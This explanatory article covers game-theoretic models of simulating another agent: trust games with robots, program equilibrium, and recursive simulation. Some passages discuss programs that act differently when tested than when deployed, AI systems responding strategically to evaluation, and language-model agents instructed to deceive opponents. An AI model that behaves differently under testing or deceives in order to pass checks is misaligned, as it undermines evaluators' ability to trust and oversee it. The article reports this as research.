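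With pure-strategy simulation, Alice would learn the password itself. At a fee of 2, she could raise her payoff from 100 to 199 and leave Bob with −1, so he almost always refuses. He can't refuse every time in equilibrium, because Alice would then stop simulating and he could safely accept. But if he accepts more than 2/101 of the time (about 2%), she does better by always simulating, and he then does better by refusing. On average, Bob gets 0 and Alice only about 2, so she loses almost the whole value of the deal by being able to predict his password.

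This example shows that exact prediction can do harm, but not that mixed-strategy simulation can do any good, since the deal works without it. To show both in one game, Kovařík and colleagues add the password stage to the partial-trust game. They also let each player opt out at the start, which gives both −200. Without simulation, the players can do no better than 0 each, which they get when Alice walks out. The paper then considers fees below 0.1:

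- With mixed-strategy simulation, the good equilibrium of the partial-trust game still exists, because Bob can protect his money with a random password. It gives Alice at least 5.7 and Bob about 17.2.
- With pure-strategy simulation, Alice could learn the password and leave Bob with −201. He therefore opts out at least 90% of the time, and both players average far below 0.

Pure-strategy simulation works better in the original trust game and mixed-strategy simulation works better in the game with passwords, so neither kind is always better. The ideal simulation for that game would reveal whether the robot will cooperate without revealing which password it will choose, but neither kind in the paper does this.

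## What the model assumes and how it compares with other models

In the basic trust game, Alice can simulate the robot to learn its exact chance of cooperating, but she gains nothing by doing so. This is partly because the robot keeps its random choice private, and partly because Alice, in this model, accepts any offer that is better for her than walking out.

### If Alice could refuse a bad robot

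After simulating, Alice always plays her best reply to the probabilities she sees, and Bob relies on this when he lowers the cooperation rate to 83.3%. If she could instead commit in advance to simulating every robot and walking out on any that cooperates less than 90% of the time, Bob would send a robot that cooperates exactly 90% of the time. Trusting it would earn Alice 120 × 0.9 − 100 = 8, or 6 after the fee of 2, and would earn Bob 100 − 80 × 0.9 = 28. She could even demand 100%, and Bob would comply because he would earn 20 instead of nothing. Alice would then earn 18 after the fee.

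But the threat isn't believable. If Bob sent an 85% robot anyway, Alice would already have paid the fee, and she would earn 2 by trusting the robot and 0 by walking out. She would need something to hold her to the refusal, such as a reputation or an agent of her own with public code. In the model, only Bob can commit in this way, which he does by choosing a robot.

Changing how Alice breaks ties would matter much less because, as Kovařík and colleagues point out, Bob could offset it with a tiny adjustment. If she walked out at exactly 83.3%, he could send an 84% robot, which would give her 0.8 and reduce his payoff by only about 0.5. He can't offset the 90% threat this way, because under it Alice refuses robots that she would strictly gain by trusting. For example, she gives up 6.8 by walking out on an 89% robot.

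### Estimating the probabilities

The model also assumes that simulation reveals the robot's probabilities exactly. Someone who reads the robot's code may find the number written there, but someone who runs copies of it can only estimate the number from a sample. If a robot cooperates with probability *p*, the standard error of the rate observed in *n* runs is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For the 88.2% robot in the partial-trust game and 100 runs, this is about 3.2 percentage points. An error of this size can change Alice's choice, because she switches between full and partial trust at exactly 88.2%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 1,040 runs, and a single fixed fee for simulation doesn't account for the extra runs.

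*Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) showed that even slight noise in observing a first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first. A second mover who is already sure what the first has done will attribute any surprising observation to noise, so the first mover can do something else without changing the second mover's response.

The partial-trust equilibrium is vulnerable to a robot that Alice doesn't expect. In this equilibrium, Bob sends either a robot that cooperates 88.2% of the time or one that always defects. If Alice runs a robot 100 times and it cooperates five times, she can rule out the one that always defects. If she is certain that Bob uses only those two, she must conclude that she has the 88.2% robot, however unlikely the sample, so she trusts it at least partially. Bob could therefore send a robot that cooperates 5% of the time and earn about 24 instead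 of 17.2.

A sensible Alice would suspect a third robot, but then the equilibrium has to be worked out again with more robots. Kovařík and colleagues leave simulation by repeated random sampling to future work.

### Whether the robot behaves the same when deployed

Simulation is useful to Alice only if the robot's probabilities are the same in the simulation and in the actual deal. If they could differ, Bob would make every robot look honest in simulation, and Alice would have no reason to simulate it. This assumption is easier to defend if she analyses the robot's code than if she runs a copy, because the code specifies what the robot does in every situation it might face.

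Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved a general result of this kind for players who act through programs. They say a player has "undetectable deviations" if the player can make a program act differently without changing what the opponent observes. If both players can do this, the outcomes of pure-strategy equilibria are exactly those of the original game. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters opportunism only if a program can't distinguish test inputs from real ones.

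Kovařík, Conitzer and others have since argued in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) that current testing works only if AI systems don't understand their situation well enough to respond to it strategically, and that this condition is likely to fail. They want evaluators to plan for strategic behaviour unless there is compelling evidence that a system is incapable of it. Their argument is about testing practice and is not a theorem, but it casts doubt on an assumption that their simulation games need.

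### One fee and one simulator

Neither player controls the fee in the model, although Kovařík and colleagues note that in practice Bob could raise it by obscuring the robot's design. In the partial-trust game, he earns the same 17.2 at any fee below about 4.76, so he gains nothing by lowering it further. If making the robot easier to analyse costs him anything, he will lower the fee only to just below 4.76, where Alice's profit is close to zero. The paper's focus on low fees therefore fits best when something other than Bob's goodwill keeps them low.

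Only Alice can simulate. If Bob's robot could also simulate Alice's agent, each simulation might contain another, and the process might never end. Some of the models below were built to solve this problem.

### What other models let players see

Related models differ in what a player can learn about the other, and in who can commit to a strategy:

| Model | What a player can learn | Price | Who can commit |
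|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-strategy simulation | The exact probabilities of Bob's robot | Fixed fee | Bob |
| Costly observation | The leader's exact action | Fixed fee | The leader |
| Espionage | A noisy report on the opponent's plan | Paid | The player spied on |
| Translucent players | Sometimes, that the other has changed plans | Free | Neither |
| Program equilibrium | The other player's code | Free | Both |
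| Recursive joint simulation | What both agents did in nested simulations | Free | Neither |

*The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Vardy, 2004) studies a follower who must pay to see what the leader has done. Kovařík and colleagues regard this as the same setting as pure-strategy simulation, but with a different focus: Vardy studies the value of commitment to the leader, while they ask whether both players gain.

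Morgan and Vardy (2013) later found that in many standard games, even a small observation cost leaves both players with the payoffs they would get if the follower couldn't observe the leader at all. A follower who already knows what to expect gains nothing by looking, so the leader goes unchecked and has no reason to keep a commitment. With pure-strategy simulation, the trust game avoids this problem because Bob defects just often enough to make checking worthwhile. Morgan and Vardy also found that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational. Occasional mistakes by the leader would likewise give the follower a reason to check.

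In *Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004), one player can buy noisy information about the other's decisions. Such information can be worth more to Alice than exact probabilities. Suppose a spy charges 2 to report the action that the robot will take, and is right 90% of the time. In the basic trust game, there is an equilibrium in which Bob defects about 4.3% of the time, and Alice hires the spy 10/11 of the time and otherwise trusts blindly. She earns about 14.8 and he earns about 18.2, whereas mixed-strategy simulation at the same price gives both of them 0. The spy reports on the action itself, so Bob can't conceal a defection by keeping its probability low.

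In Halpern and Pass's *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013), players believe that if they changed their strategy, the other player might notice and change too. Nobody gives up any payoff to get information. Capraro and Halpern's *Translucent Players* (2016) gives the example of a player who believes that the other would detect a switch with some fixed probability. Suppose Bob plans to cooperate and Alice plans to trust him. If she would notice a switch to defection with probability *α* and walk out, defecting would earn him 100(1 − *α*), so he would keep to his plan if *α* were at least 80%. Alice also simulates 80% of the time in the equilibrium with pure-strategy simulation, because in both cases she has to catch Bob that often to make defecting unprofitable.

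These models all assume that a player who may be observed reacts to that possibility. Kovařík and colleagues describe Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) as instead drawing the simulated agent from a fixed population. Simulation is then useful for screening. If half of all robots always cooperated and half always defected, Alice would earn 0.5 × 20 − 2 = 8 by simulating, even if she learned only probabilities. Trust collapses in the 2025 model because Bob chooses his robot anticipating the simulation.

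### Programs that simulate each other

Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 model of program equilibrium lets both players commit. Each submits a program that reads the other's source code and then acts. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always gives each player a higher payoff, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If both submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, neither gains by switching, because the other's program would then defect. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can support any achievable payoffs that give each player at least their minimax value, which is the lowest payoff the other player can hold them to. But the arrangement is brittle, because even trivially different versions of the program would defect against each other.

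Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust program in 2019. With a small probability it cooperates without simulating its opponent, and otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies the simulated move. The small probability guarantees that the chain of simulations eventually ends. But the program risks running forever if it simulates several opponents, and even with two players it supports only some of the outcomes that Tennenholtz's approach supports.

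Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study what programs of this kind can achieve. In one of their examples, a trust game, Alice has $3, which she can keep or send to Bob. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and Bob can keep everything or return $4. Alice's program could run Bob's twice, using separate random numbers, and send the money only if both runs return the $4.

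If Bob's program is greedy with probability *q*, Alice sends the money with probability (1 − *q*)², and Bob then earns 2 + 4*q* on average. His expected payoff is therefore 2 − 6*q*² + 4*q*³, which is highest when *q* is zero, so he is always fair. With only one test run, his payoff would be 2 + 2*q* − 4*q*², and he would do best by being greedy a quarter of the time.

Alice learns much less from two runs than she would from exact probabilities, yet she gets full cooperation because her program commits her to refuse after a single bad run. The same rule would deter Bob from defecting in the $100,000 trust game if she ran his robot four times. A robot that defected with probability *q* would earn him (1 − *q*)⁴(20 + 80*q*), which is also highest when *q* is zero. The ability to commit can therefore matter more than precise information. But this equilibrium holds only if simulation is free,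 because with a fee Alice would do better against an always-fair program by sending the money unchecked.

#### Shared randomness

The programs can achieve more if they all read the same sequence of random numbers. In the construction by Cooper and colleagues, each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below a small threshold. If the count is zero, the program acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence, treats the results as the history of earlier rounds, and chooses its action in response. Because all the programs read the same numbers, they count the same number of rounds, and the simulations end. A simulated program can't determine how many rounds come after its own, or therefore whether its action is the real one.

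Cooper and colleagues proved a folk theorem for these programs, showing that they can support any achievable payoffs that give each player strictly more than their minimax value. The programs can also detect when another program consults its private random numbers, and punish it. In the trust game, Bob's private randomness makes him untrustworthy. With these programs, he could keep it but would lose by using it.

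Another example shows how cooperation can depend on the programs sharing randomness. Three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A lone defector takes 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9 whatever the third does. With shared randomness, the other two pirates see the same defection in their simulations and both hire lawyers, so cooperation is an equilibrium.

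Without shared randomness, a pirate can defect three quarters of the time. Each of the others notices in at most three quarters of cases, and they notice independently, so both hire a lawyer at most 9/16 of the time. The defector averages at least 10.66, more than the 10 she gets by cooperating. Cooper and colleagues proved that programs that learn about each other only through simulation can't avoid this problem if they can't retaliate by running forever. The folk theorem does hold without shared randomness if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action.

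#### Simulations within simulations

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) replaces separate simulations with one device that shows both agents a simulation of their encounter. The simulated agents have the same device, and so do the agents inside their simulation. If each attempt to simulate has a 1% chance of failing, there are on average 99 nested simulations for every real encounter.

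Suppose each agent cooperates unless it has seen the other defect in a simulation. An agent gains from defecting only in the real encounter, but it can't tell whether its encounter is real. It is far more likely to be in a simulation, where defecting would only make the other agent retaliate later, so it cooperates. The paper proves that this game is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly without a fixed end. A single simulation wouldn't work, because an agent that had just watched the simulation would know that it was in the real world.

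Like other repeated games, this one has unfair equilibria. For example, one agent could force the other to accept exploitation whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten. Cooper and colleagues describe their shared-randomness programs as, very roughly, a decentralised version of the device.

### Cooperative AI and the experimental evidence

Conitzer and Oesterheld's *Foundations of Cooperative AI* set out the research programme behind many of these models. *Imperfect-Recall Games* draws on it for a case where one copy of an agent doesn't know what another has just learned.

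As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to test the 2025 paper's predictions directly, either with people or with AI agents. The closest laboratory study is Morgan and Várdy's *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (2004), which concerns paying to observe a commitment rather than simulating an agent with private randomness. Two more recent studies of programs that read each other build on related work and cite the 2023 simulation paper.

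Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. They used 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84.2% when they scrambled every name in the code. The models did significantly worse on programs that used randomness, for which they had to answer yes or no rather than estimate probabilities.

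In a second experiment, agents based on the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a game of collecting coins on a grid. Each of the ten independent runs had ten rounds, and the agents could read the opponent's previous program before writing their next one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents. One of them wrote a program for the coin game that tried each possible move and simulated the opponent's reply, much as Alice does.

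The researchers then modelled populations in which the more successful types became more common. Plain payoff-maximisers took over in the coin game, while in the prisoner's dilemma either the cooperative or the deceptive type could persist. Reading code therefore did not guarantee cooperation. Agents could read it for free, so the experiment can't show whether they would buy information at the rates the theory predicts.

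Duclaux and colleagues varied how much information eight programs had about each other in the prisoner's dilemma. They computed equilibria as transparency rose in steps of 0.01 from 0, where a program gets no information about its opponent, to 1, where it identifies the opponent exactly. Each program cooperated only if it assigned a high enough probability to facing a program it was designed to cooperate with. When the required probability was 80%, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 led to mutual defection. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it.

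At a required confidence of 50%, the transparency threshold for cooperation was only 0.14 if programs learned about each other's behaviour, or 0.07 if they learned about the text of each other's code. At 100%, cooperation needed full transparency. The sharp thresholds depend on a convention for pairings whose outcomes the researchers couldn't prove. Under the opposite convention, high transparency still supports full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. Players in these games are uncertain about which program the opponent has submitted, whereas in Kovařík and colleagues' model, Alice can know which robot she faces and still not know what it will do.
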